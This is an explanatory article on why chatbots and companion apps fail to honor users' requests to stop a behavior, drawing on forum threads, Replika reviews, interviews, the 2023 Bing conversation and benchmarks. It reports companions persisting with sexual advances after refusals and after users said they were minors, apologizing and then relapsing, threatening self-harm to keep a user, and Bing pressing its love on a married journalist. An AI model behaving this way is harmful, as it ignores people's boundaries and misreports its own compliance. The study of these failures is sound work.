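# Why conversational models fail to honor a user's request to stop a behavior

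## Kinds of stop request and kinds of failure

A stop request is a message that a user sends during a conversation to ask a chatbot to end some behavior. People ask chatbots to stop flirting, leave a subject alone, drop a character, or quit using a particular phrase or punctuation mark. Sometimes the request works, but the behavior may also continue in the next reply, or stop and return a few messages later, perhaps after an apology. Users report these failures with general assistants such as ChatGPT and with companion and roleplay apps such as Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters.

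### How a chat model produces a reply

Each of these products uses a large language model, a program trained on a huge collection of writing to continue text. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights, which are set during training and, in an ordinary chat product, don't change during a conversation.

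Each time the user sends a message, the software assembles one long document and the model works from that, so the model doesn't learn from a complaint the way a person would. The document opens with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually can't see, written by the operator (the company or developer that built the product on the model). The user's messages and the model's replies follow in order, with the newest message last. Saved preferences, such as ChatGPT's "custom instructions", are also added as text. The document has a maximum length, called the context window, and anything the software leaves out of the document has no effect on the reply.

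A stop request is one more line in that document. Suppose the system prompt describes a flirtatious character, forty earlier replies flirt, and the newest message asks for the flirting to stop. All of this text bears on the next words, and the request has to outweigh the rest. Nothing switches off when it arrives. (An operator can add software that edits replies after the model has written them. For a punctuation mark that would be trivial. For flirting it's a good deal harder.)

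A model's weights also make some behaviors more likely. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or rewards after the first round of learning, shapes how long a model's answers are, how warm they sound, and what it declines to do. An operator or a user can then add a persona, a character with a name and a temperament for the model to keep up. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, describes a service built from such characters, each with its own personality and background. A persona comes from text that somebody could edit, whereas a habit from fine-tuning can continue without any text in the document to support it.

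### Withdrawing an instruction and objecting to a habit

People use the word "stop" for two rather different requests.

Sometimes the user withdraws an earlier instruction, which technical papers also call "revoked". *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a bulleted summary, adds a limit of a hundred words, and later cancels the bullets. When the user returns to the summary after asking about something else, the model should still follow the word limit but not bring back the bullets.

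At other times the user objects to unrequested behavior, which comes from the model's habits, the persona or the design of the product. *Chai AI*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warns that sexual and violent content on the roleplay app Chai may appear "unexpectedly or unprompted". A user who tells a Chai character to stop producing such content isn't withdrawing an earlier instruction.

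To honor a withdrawal, the model has to drop a rule and return to its default behavior. To honor an objection, it has to follow a new rule, contrary to its default, in every later reply. A model that read only the newest message would never keep following a withdrawn instruction, because it would lose the instruction along with the cancellation, but it would break every ban as soon as the user moved on to something else.

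Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, applies this distinction to research on long conversations. Most of that research studies instructions that lose their influence while still in effect, whereas Zhu studies instructions that keep their influence after being cancelled. By this distinction, when a user bans flirting and the model keeps flirting, the main failure is that the ban has lost its influence, and the model's habit of flirting adds to the problem.

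The distinction matters because experiments on stopping, including both of these, mostly test withdrawn instructions, while complaints mostly concern behavior that nobody requested, such as the unwanted romance that young Character.AI users describe in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). In a typical experiment, a scripted user imposes a rule and later lifts it, and a program checks whether the output still follows it. Varshney and Yadav do include some bans, such as one on the word "very", but they score them as rules to keep, separately from the withdrawn ones. Avoiding "very" is also a milder test than stopping romantic behavior in a persona whose whole description is romantic.

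Some stop requests both cancel a user's earlier instruction and ask the model to break a habit. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays with no formatting instructions, and ten of them added some headings, bullets, lists or bold type. With many models, a user who requests bullets and later asks for them to stop is therefore doing both. Roleplay is harder to classify. A user might pick a character described as a jealous boyfriend, enjoy the jealousy for a week, and then want it to stop, having only partly asked for it in the first place.

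### How a stop request fails

In an invented conversation, a companion app user asks Theo, a character the operator's system prompt describes as warm and playful, for help rehearsing a job interview. Theo offers a practice question and calls the user "gorgeous". The user asks Theo to stop using pet names. The next reply begins, "Next question, gorgeous." This is an immediate failure because the behavior continues in the first reply after the request.

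The user repeats the request, and the model replies, "You're right, I'm sorry, no more pet names. Ready, sweetheart?" This is both a promise without a change and an immediate failure, because the model uses a pet name in the same reply as its apology.

After a third request the reply is a plain interview question. Anyone who stopped checking here would record a success. But the user answers the question, and the reply to that begins, "Great answer, darling." The request has led to compliance and then relapse. Relapse means that the behavior appears after the stop request although nothing still in force calls for it. (Had the system prompt ordered pet names, there would be a prior question about whose instruction wins.)

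If the model had answered the third request with "I am an AI model and cannot take part in roleplay. Please state your question," it would have dropped the pet names, but also Theo, the warmth and the rehearsal. This reply overshoots by dropping more than the user asked, yet it would pass a test that only counted pet names. Varshney and Yadav guard against that by counting a conversation as a success only if every reply follows all the rules still in force and none of the withdrawn ones. In their example, a model that dropped the word limit along with the bullets would fail.

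Outside invented dialogues, models also promise to stop a behavior and then continue it. Zhu describes a coding assistant that adds a function called audit_log to every solution at the user's request. The user later withdraws the requirement, but several turns after that the assistant is still writing the function, occasionally next to a comment saying it was removed. Zhu therefore scores the code and ignores what the surrounding text claims about it. Under this rule, a reply that mentions the old requirement only to explain that it no longer applies isn't counted as a failure.

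OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), an announcement promoting a new model, shows a milder case in the older GPT-5. The model is told to always answer in six words, and it agrees in six words. Its next reply opens with a six-word question about Japan but continues for several more sentences. The reply after that is six words long again, so a check on a single reply could find either success or failure, depending on the reply chosen.

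A reply can both promise to stop and break that promise because an apology is a likely continuation after a complaint, "sweetheart" is a likely continuation in Theo's voice, and no mechanism forces the two to agree. Varshney and Yadav found a related split in a small model that they had trained to list the current and cancelled rules before answering. The list was usually right on familiar kinds of dialogue, but the answer often followed a cancelled rule. An acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that the model will stop.

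An investigator can conclude more from a relapse after a clean reply than from an immediate failure. The clean reply shows that the model could act on the request, so the investigator needs to explain what changed between that reply and the later one. In an immediate failure, the request may have been too weak to outweigh the rest of the document, or the model may have taken it to mean something else.

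### How far a request reaches

"No more pet names" could apply to the next reply, the rest of the chat, or every chat from now on. It could also apply to only part of each reply. In *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, an undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person reports decent results from letting ChatGPT use the dashes in its remarks about a revision but never in the revised text. Another posts a long prompt that bans them in all future messages "until I say otherwise".

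A stop request can also fail because the product doesn't pass it to the model. A request typed into one chat doesn't carry over to a new one unless the software copies it there through a memory feature or a setting. Until November 2025, changes to ChatGPT's custom instructions applied only to chats started afterwards; with GPT-5.1, OpenAI extended them to existing chats. Before then, a user who banned something in the settings and returned to an existing chat would have seen no effect, even if the model followed every instruction it received.

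### The em dash

The best-known stop request is to stop using em dashes, or long dashes. ChatGPT used them so heavily that many people came to treat them as a sign of machine-written text, and users who wanted to pass the text on wanted them removed. Hardly anyone had asked for the dashes, the ban can be stated in five words, and anyone can count the violations.

The complaints include examples of most of the failures above. In *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, another undated forum thread, a user writes that ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed the rule but kept using the dashes in the same conversation. Another user selected a sentence and asked ChatGPT to remove its em dash, but the replacement also contained one. In the thread with the split rule, a user reports that the dashes return "two drafts later" after a reminder. That thread also contains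 an apology from ChatGPT that attributes the problem to a flaw "hardcoded into the marrow" of its training. This explanation may be right, but it isn't evidence about the cause because ChatGPT generated it the same way as any other reply.

In November 2025, on the day GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo acknowledged in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that custom instructions about em dashes hadn't worked as they should, and promised that instructions would now "stick across multiple turns". Two days later, Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) reported a post in which OpenAI's chief executive said that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when custom instructions tell it not to use em dashes.

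Altman's claim was about a standing setting and didn't cover a request typed in the middle of a chat. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that ChatGPT's default behavior hadn't changed either. Some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT using dashes despite the instruction. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write an apology for ruining the em dash and posted it, and the apology contained an em dash. According to heise online's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI was more careful in that post than Altman had been, saying that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding the dash.

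In February and March 2026, Freeburg tested four models by having them write essays of about a thousand words on ten topics, with and without a ban in the request.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no instruction | With formatting and em dashes both banned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 1.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

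GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, obeyed completely, but it had little habit left to suppress, so its zero is weak evidence of obedience. The zero for Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence because that model had a strong habit and a plain ban stopped it. In both cases, the ban was in the same message as the task, and the model had only one essay to write. Freeburg didn't test whether a ban issued halfway through a chat still holds five replies later, which is what the forum users were complaining about.

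### Who is speaking in a roleplay

In a roleplay, the user writes one character and the model writes another. When the user types, "Stop! Let go of me," the user may want the model to stop, or may equally be writing a line for the heroine and expect the villain to hang on.

People who roleplay with each other needed to distinguish the player's voice from the character's long before chatbots, so they mark messages as in character or out of character. RP Repository's *IC/OOC posts* tells players to put double parentheses around anything they write as themselves. Chatbot apps have adopted the convention. FictionLab's *OOC Commands* describes out-of-character messages as a way for users to step outside the story, including to set boundaries. The roleplay app JanitorAI advises users to mark such messages clearly to prevent confusion.

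The model, though, processes parentheses as text like everything else, so they may not have the intended effect. Melting, another roleplay app, tells users on its help page that an unexpected response to an out-of-character message is normal use, not a service error, and recommends steering the story from inside. That is reasonable advice for changing the mood of a scene but poor advice for somebody who wants the scene to end.

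Some users find that a direct request works well enough. One Character.AI user in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) tells the bot mid-conversation to stop doing something, then deletes that message so the story still reads smoothly. Deleting the message presumably also removes the request from the model's context, so only the corrected reply is left to keep the behavior from returning.

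Stepping out of the fiction can also work only for a while. *"YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!" Affirmative Narration as Interactional Strategy* (2026) looks at the journalist Kevin Roose's 2023 conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had taken on an emotional persona. When Roose asked it to switch back into search mode and help him buy a rake, its replies became dry and informative. The paper treats this as the end of the persona, but according to Roose's column in *The New York Times*, the chatbot later went back to declaring its love.

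A safeword is a stricter kind of stop request. It is a word fixed in advance that always means the player wants to stop, whatever is happening in the story. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to one. The system prompt told each model to play the villain of a game, stay in character, and respect the player's safety signals. The safeword was "lantern". Another model, GPT-5-mini, played the users and scored the replies across 240 conversations of up to eight turns with each model.

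Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B overrode the safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed by breaking character instead, which it did in 73%. Its breaks clustered where players used out-of-game controls or stepped outside the roleplay, so some may have been closer to caution than to error. A player who has just given a safety signal such as "lantern" would probably rather the model drop the villain role than continue it. These percentages don't show how often the failures occur in everyday use, because a language model wrote the scenarios to put the instructions under pressure, and the method tries variations on whatever produced a failure.

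## What users report

The em dash is a mild example of a behavior that users can't stop. Researchers who study users' complaints have mostly looked at companion apps, where the behavior is usually flirting or sexual talk that users never asked for. Their evidence comes from app reviews, interviews and forum posts. One early case, Kevin Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot, has a full public transcript.

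### Reviews of Replika

Replika is a companion app made by Luka. The user customizes a character and chooses its role, such as friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language Google Play reviews of the app, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and used a sentiment classifier to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment by the app. Human readers rejected 240 as false alarms and sorted the other 800 by what the reviewer described.

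They labeled 177 reviews (22.1%) as persistent misbehavior. In the clearest of these the user had refused outright. One reviewer complained that the chatbot "attempted to have sex with me after I said no several times", and another that it went on flirting after repeated rejections. (The researchers reworded the reviews so that nobody could find the originals by searching, so these aren't the users' exact words.)

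The label applies whenever the app kept doing something inappropriate, though, whether or not the user refused. It covers a reviewer who complains of constant requests for sex without mentioning any objection, and one who told the character about being in a relationship and expected that to make it stop. The number of failed stop requests could therefore be lower than 177. It could also be higher, because another 317 reviews were too vague for the researchers to classify beyond "harassment".

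Another label, which can overlap with persistent misbehavior, covers 85 reviews (10.6%) in which the app's own controls failed. Some of these users had downvoted the unwanted messages, told the character to stop, or chosen a relationship setting that should have ruled out romance. One chose the brother setting to avoid advances and got them anyway. Users who had chosen the romantic partner setting also complained, including one who had paid $5 for it and found the character's roleplay more like assault than romance.

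These controls work in different ways, so they may fail for different reasons. A downvote is feedback to the company and may never enter the model's input for its next reply. A relationship setting only helps if the software turns it into an instruction and that instruction has enough influence on the model's replies. It is less clear how the word "stop" works. Namvarpour and colleagues describe it as a safety feature that should halt the conversation's direction, which suggests that the app treated it as a command. If so, ordinary software may have failed to detect the word. If the word was simply part of the conversation, its effect on the model's reply also depended on everything else in that conversation.

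Some users didn't know they could enter a direct command. Vice's "My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me" (2023) reports that L.C. Kent, who downloaded Replika in 2021, openly explained his discomfort to the character because he thought he was teaching it. He learned only later that he could have used a command. Most people would explain their discomfort to another person, and the app presented itself as a companion that learned from its user.

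The review counts can't be turned into a failure rate. The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of all the reviews collected, but one review can sum up months of chatting, and most conversations never lead to a review. Hardly anyone would go to an app store to report that a character stopped flirting when asked, so the reviews don't show how often characters comply.

The filtering also removed some complaints. The human readers checked only the reviews GPT-3.5 had flagged, so any complaints it missed were not counted. To keep costs down, the researchers had also excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens (words or pieces of words). A review that describes what the user typed, what the character replied and what happened three messages later would easily exceed that limit. The remaining reviews are good evidence that people said no and that the advances continued, but they rarely show whether the character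 ignored the request immediately or stopped for a while and then resumed.

*What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, a summary of the study from the researchers' institution, Drexel University, mistakenly gives the 22% as a share of users. The figure is a share of the 800 harassment complaints, and the share of all Replika users who had this experience is unknown.

### Complaints and product changes

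Namvarpour and colleagues also compared the monthly share of harassment complaints with a history of the app. They pieced the history together from accounts by Replika's developers, a Reddit post by Luka chief executive Eugenia Kuyda, and an update log kept by users.

| Date | Change at Replika | Share of reviews complaining of harassment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March to June 2020 | Replika adopts the language model GPT-2, then gets early access to the larger GPT-3 | Rises |
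| January to August 2021 | Replika drops GPT-3 and moves to an in-house GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback | Rises |
| September 2022 | Characters can send selfies, with erotic ones at first only from female characters | Surges |
| December 2022 | Male characters can send erotic selfies | Peaks at 2.97% |
| Early 2023 | Replika restricts erotic roleplay | Falls sharply |

One sentence of the paper dates the peak to December 2023. That must be a mistake, since the reviews end in October 2023 and the paper's timeline links the highest share to the release of male selfies in December 2022. The earlier date also fits the researchers' remark that the peak came just before the press began covering the story.

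The 2023 restriction followed that press coverage and an order from Italy's data protection authority, which barred Replika from using Italian users' data because of the risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Complaints then dropped. Luka could apparently reduce the behavior quickly across the whole product, even though users had been unable to stop it in their own chats by saying no.

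The drop is little evidence of how characters respond to stop requests. If characters make fewer advances, fewer users have reason to object, so complaints will fall even if characters ignore a "no" as often as before. The measure is also a share of all reviews, so it depends on what other people were writing about. Many users were attached to erotic roleplay, and its removal was controversial. Angry reviews about the removal would have lowered the share of harassment complaints even if characters behaved the same. Press coverage could have raised the share before the drop by prompting people to report things they had earlier dismissed.

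The rises in complaints are no easier to explain. In 2020, Replika changed its model while the pandemic was bringing in lonely new users. The sharpest rise, in late 2022, accompanied a new selfie feature, and the timeline lists no model change then. Complaints go back to the app's release in 2017, years before it adopted GPT-2, so large language models can't be the whole cause.

It is uncertain even which model was running at the peak. Kuyda's post from August 2021 describes a fine-tuned GPT-2, whereas Vice, drawing on Replika's website, reported in 2023 that the app used the company's own GPT-3 model together with scripted dialogue. A reviewer can't tell which of these produced a given message. Afsaneh Razi, who helped lead the study, told Drexel University that the underlying cause was probably training on users' own conversations without screening out harmful ones. Kuyda's account of fine-tuning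 on user feedback makes that plausible, but reviews can't confirm it because they contain nothing about the training data.

### Scripts and sales prompts

Because some of the dialogue is scripted, a message in the chat may not come from a model at all. Vice reported that a free Replika account kept the character in the role of a friend, while a $69.99 subscription unlocked flirting, sexting and erotic roleplay. In the Play Store reviews, 93 people (11.6% of the 800) complained that the character started a romantic or sexual exchange and that an offer to subscribe followed. Several received a blurred picture that they took to be a nude, with a prompt to pay for a clear view.

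One reviewer reported that the seventh message in a first conversation offered blurred lingerie pictures because the character "missed" the user. A language model could produce that message, but so could a rule that sends every new free user an offer at about that point. A user on Replika's Reddit forum found that the pictures came from a database of illustrations sorted by pose and skin color, so they didn't depend much on the conversation.

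A user who types "stop" and then receives another blurred picture will reasonably conclude that the character ignored the request. But if a timer sent the picture, the model may have followed the request in everything it wrote. To prevent the next picture, the company would have to change the timer rule, because training the model to be more obedient would not affect the timer.

Some reviewers also encountered what looked like a crude keyword filter that marked sexual subjects as premium content. One wanted to discuss a personal problem that was "somewhat sexual" and couldn't mention it without paying. If the app worked that way, a message complaining about sexual content could conceivably have triggered the same sales prompt the user was complaining about. Confirming this would require examining the software.

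The paywall gives reason to suspect that the company profited from the persistence. Users' wishes were more varied than the one-star reviews suggest. One user who spoke to Vice had bought a subscription only for sexual roleplay. Another, a rape survivor who went by "S", had found the app very helpful for her depression until her character said that it had dreamed of raping her. She later steered it toward gentle behavior and valued the sexual roleplay that followed, but she objected that such content "shouldn't be a default thing". Kent likewise asked for sexual content to be opt-in, because opting out was nearly impossible.

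### Apologies and refusals

Interviews can provide details that one-line reviews leave out, especially about how a companion responds when told to stop. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion that began when they were between 18 and 25. The participants had used products ranging from Character.AI and Replika to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each interview lasted about an hour. Thirteen participants also filled in a kind of diary by going back through their chat histories and sharing screenshots of particular moments.

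A 21-year-old Character.AI user was typing out a dinner scene with her companion when the character began saying that it couldn't control itself and that she looked "delicious". She told it, "Stop. Don't do that. Shut up." As she remembers it, the character twice said it was sorry and then "would start doing the same weird stuff again".

Many users complain that a model apologizes and then resumes the behavior. This participant described the same pattern, though from memory and not from a log. It's unclear from her account whether a few clean replies came between the apology and the next advance. The model may also have treated her words as a line in the scene, although she meant them. Nothing in her message marked it as coming from the player, and a character who apologizes for losing control and then loses it again is consistent fiction.

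Another participant, a 20-year-old user of the app Maoxiang, got no apology. Her companion turned every topic toward sex, even when she asked a question she wanted answered. When she said she didn't like this, they argued, and the companion told her that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. She concluded that "he couldn't change". The model openly refused her request while staying in character, which at least didn't mislead her about what would happen next. Its explanation is no more reliable than ChatGPT's remark about a flaw in its training, because a model playing a lustful boyfriend will give the reasons that character would give.

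The most alarming reply in the study was a companion's threat to kill itself when the Character.AI user tried to end her relationship with it. Another user had created the companion from a book character with a mental illness, and over time it had become insulting and possessive toward her. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough that she is now afraid to try such a relationship again. The persona may explain much of this behavior, since a model following a description of an unstable character could produce such a threat as part of the role.

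Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their participants' accounts support the claim that the companions behaved that way, but interviews with users can't show whether anybody designed them to. The study also doesn't establish how common such replies are, because it had 16 participants, and the researchers approached some of them because they had already posted about their experiences. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share as screenshots.

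Forum posts provide many more accounts, each with less detail. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 3,930 posts that appeared to concern teenagers and their AI companions, narrowed from 895,600 posts in 260 Reddit communities. Two of its three authors also worked on the Replika study. A language model used clues such as a stated age or a mention of parents and exams to estimate which posts were written by 13- to 17-year-olds. Nobody verified the ages. The researchers then grouped 17,053 short quotations from these posts by topic and read through the groups.

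Some posts describe chatbots that did not respect users' boundaries. One user told the system to stop, and it replied that it would continue. Others reported that characters kept making advances and physically restraining the user's character after the user tried to end the scene. One of these users resorted to editing the chatbot's messages by hand. This is a sensible workaround, but the user then has to write the chatbot's response as well as their own request to stop.

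In other posts, the user had set a limit in advance. One user created a character as a parent figure, and it repeatedly turned the relationship sexual. Another specified a persona's gender and pronouns, but the model described body parts the persona didn't have. These users were complaining that the model didn't retain an earlier instruction. Their experience is much like that of a failed stop request, since in both cases the user has to keep correcting the model.

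One young person said during a roleplay that they were underage, but the sexual language and unwanted touching continued. Similar accounts appear in the Replika reviews, 21 of which came from people who described themselves as minors. One of these reviewers, who was in elementary school, wrote that the character had begun flirting and calling the two of them a couple. A child who discloses their age expects this behavior to stop, and it should stop without a further request.

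In the Reddit study, Namvarpour and colleagues placed 801 posts, about a fifth of the total, in a group about chatbots that drift into romantic, sexual or gendered behavior despite what the user wanted. That fraction shouldn't be read as a rate, and the researchers say their result maps the discussion and doesn't estimate prevalence. The search favored posts with words suggesting attachment, distress or overuse, which would draw in people having trouble, and the group includes complaints about a persona's gender as well as about advances. The quotations are paraphrases, as in the Replika study.

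Together with the reviews, these accounts leave little doubt that the failure is real. People have described it on several products, over years, and to researchers using different methods. They also describe similar feelings about it. Reviewers of Replika called the app creepy and disgusting, and a few reported panic attacks or said it had traumatized them. Several had come for help with anxiety or loneliness, which made the advances harder to dismiss. However, nearly all of this evidence relies on users' memory of how they worded the request and what replies followed.

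### The Bing conversation

In early February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine and let selected people try it. Kevin Roose talked to it on the evening of Valentine's Day. He told The Ringer (2023) that the conversation lasted about two hours and came to some 10,000 words, and *The New York Times* published the transcript.

Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*, recounts Roose's conversation with the chatbot. Roose asked about its "shadow self", a psychological term for the darker part of the mind that a person represses. The chatbot told him that it wanted to be human, that its real name was Sydney, and then that it loved him. Roose said he didn't understand why and asked it to explain. It listed reasons, including that he was the best person it had ever met. When he asked whether it was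 love-bombing him, it denied that it was manipulating him.

He then tried to get away from the subject by pointing out that the chatbot didn't know his name and that he was married. It answered, "You're married, but you're not in love." When he said that his marriage was happy, it told him that he and his wife had just had a boring Valentine's Day. He changed the subject several more times, and the chatbot returned to love each time, sometimes after a detour. It gave the dry, helpful replies about buying a rake during this stretch. Its last message was "I just want to love you and be loved by you", with a tearful emoji.

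In the transcript, when Roose gave his marriage as a reason to stop, the chatbot made the marriage its next topic. Its later declarations of love count as a relapse, because it had dropped the romance during the exchange about rakes. The relapse may reflect persona momentum, in which the many loving replies already in the conversation make further ones more likely.

The conversation is an imperfect test of stop requests. Pringle describes Roose arguing and changing the subject, which are weaker signals than a plain instruction to stop. According to Mollman (2023), Roose also admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone, so he had invited the confessional persona, though not necessarily the declarations of love. Even a complete transcript omits the system prompt, so readers can't see what instructions Microsoft had given the model about its character or how to handle a user's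 discomfort.

In a post reported by GeekWire, Microsoft said that Bing tended to go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, when it could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, which also tended to answer in the tone in which people addressed it. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, similarly said of Roose's experience that the further a user teases the system down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

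Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* then announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation so that the model wouldn't "get confused". Microsoft said that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It also promised to look into raising the caps.

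Capping conversation length was an easy fix for a search engine, and it would have made a two-hour courtship impossible, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than it might seem. Microsoft had the usage data to compare long sessions with short ones, but its announcement gives only the share of conversations that were long, not how often they went wrong. The cap also wiped out whatever manner the chatbot had fallen into, so any improvement could have come from that or from the shorter conversations.

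The cap also did not make the model better at honoring a request. A user who objected to something in the third turn would see only two more replies after the one that answered the objection, which left little time for the behavior to return. Clearing the conversation then removed the objection, so a behavior that came from the system prompt or from training could start again in the next session. A companion app would have trouble adopting the same remedy, because a character that forgets its user every five messages would be a poor companion.

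## Controlled tests of withdrawn instructions

Researchers who write the test conversations themselves know exactly what the user asked for and when, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. They can also check the replies with a program and rerun a conversation with one message changed. Three benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) from August to October 2026 use this approach to test instructions that a user gives and then takes back, or proposes and then turns down.

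### Cancelling one function out of several

Zhu's benchmark, RELAPSE-Code, uses 67 short Python exercises from an older coding test. In each conversation, the user states the exercise and then asks for several extra functions that do nothing. In one script, the user asks for a program that makes palindromes and then, in five separate messages, for functions named audit_log, sanitize_args, verify_bounds, helper_check and validate_input. After an unrelated request about documentation, the user cancels sanitize_args by name and asks the model to keep the code lean. The model then writes the program, and a checker counts a relapse if the program defines sanitize_args.

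Empty functions suit these tests well because they don't affect whether the program works, and a model would hardly ever add a function called sanitize_args to a palindrome exercise unasked. If the function is there, it almost certainly came from the cancelled instruction.

Zhu varied the number of extra functions, and also whether unrelated messages came between the requests and the cancellation. The user always cancelled only one function, and the others stayed in force. These are the relapse rates for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba with about eight billion weights:

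| Extra functions requested | Cancelled right after the requests | Cancelled after unrelated messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 0.304 | 0.403 |

Zhu chose the comparison between two and eight functions, with the delay, as the main test before collecting the data. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max (from the same family) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in 600 and 594 programs respectively. With samples of that size, each model's true relapse rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.

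The scripts contain only the user's messages, so the model has no earlier program of its own to copy from when it writes one. Persona momentum therefore can't explain these relapses. Having the cancelled request still in its context was enough to make the small model relapse.

This also means the benchmark doesn't reproduce the failure of Zhu's coding assistant, which had already written audit_log several times before the user withdrew the request. Each conversation ends with a single program, so the benchmark can detect only immediate failures. A model that would comply once and then relapse counts as a success.

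Some of the rise in relapses from two functions to eight may come from slips in keeping track of the list. With eight, the model has to write seven nearly identical functions and leave out one. Qwen3-8B obeyed about 98% of the instructions still in force, so it had a strong tendency to write whatever was on the list. The steep rise is therefore hard to apply to companion apps, where a user who bans one pet name doesn't usually want the character to keep using seven others.

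### Formatting rules that come and go

Before training their own model, Varshney and Yadav tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns. The model answered every message, giving 1,438 replies in total, so its earlier replies were part of the conversation. The user added, changed and canceled rules about the form of the answer, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas, using an exact number of bullets or ending with a set phrase, with no more than three rules in force at once. In half of the conversations, the user asked about something unrelated and then returned to the task.

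Counting relapses is harder here than with empty functions, because a reply can follow a cancelled rule by accident. Even without instructions, about 95% of the model's replies don't contain the word "very", so a reply without it after the user lifts a ban on the word doesn't show that the model is still following the ban. Varshney and Yadav therefore counted relapses only for rules that the model satisfies by chance at most 10% of the time. They treated the old version of a changed rule as cancelled unless following the new version meant following the old one too. For example, a reply that keeps to a new limit of 80 words also keeps to an old limit of 100.

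The researchers ran the conversations twice, once as ordinary chat and once with a system prompt telling the model to list the current and cancelled instructions before each answer. In the results below, retention is the share of current instructions that a reply obeys.

| Measure | Ordinary chat | Writing a list of rules first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retention | 79.3% | 58.7% |
| Relapse | 10.9% | 16.2% |
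| Conversations with no error in any reply | 27.5% | 8.8% |

Having the model write the list before answering made every measure worse. Only 0.3% of the lists matched the true state of the rules exactly. The model left rules out, mixed up different kinds of rule, and invented some from the content of the task. It always left the list of cancelled rules empty. Exact matching is a strict standard, since a single missing rule fails it, but the model then had a faulty list in its context when it answered.

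In ordinary chat, the model failed to obey about 21% of the rules in force and kept following about 11% of the cancelled ones. The 21% figure is more relevant to a user who objects to behavior they never requested, because breaking a ban on flirting, for example, would count as a retention failure. The 11% figure applies to a user who asked for bullet points and no longer wants them.

Relapse rates also differ among small models. On a related set of 300 conversations with more kinds of rules, the rate was 13.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 23.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size.

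### Changes that the user accepts or rejects

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user merely considers a change. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks in arithmetic, writing code, querying databases, and calling software tools with the right settings. Another language model plays the user and reveals the details of each task gradually.

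In one task, a chef buys four bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends $300. The conversation about the onions comes in four versions, which are the same until the user has mentioned the four bags:

- With no change, the user simply goes on to the weight and the price.
- In the neutral version, the user first asks two questions about the number of bags, such as how it enters the calculation. The number stays at four.
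- In the rejected version, the user suggests two bags and then says, "Ignore that revision." The answer is still $300.
- In the accepted version, the user makes the same suggestion and then adopts it. The answer becomes $150.

Only the final answer counts. These are the percentages of correct answers for eight models, with the four areas combined according to their number of tasks:

| Model | No change | Neutral questions | Accepted change | Rejected change |
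| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 31.9 | 25.8 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 56.8 | 48.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.4 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.8 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62.3 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 59.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 62.1 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 63.0 | 60.9 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| Average | 55.4 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 47.4 |

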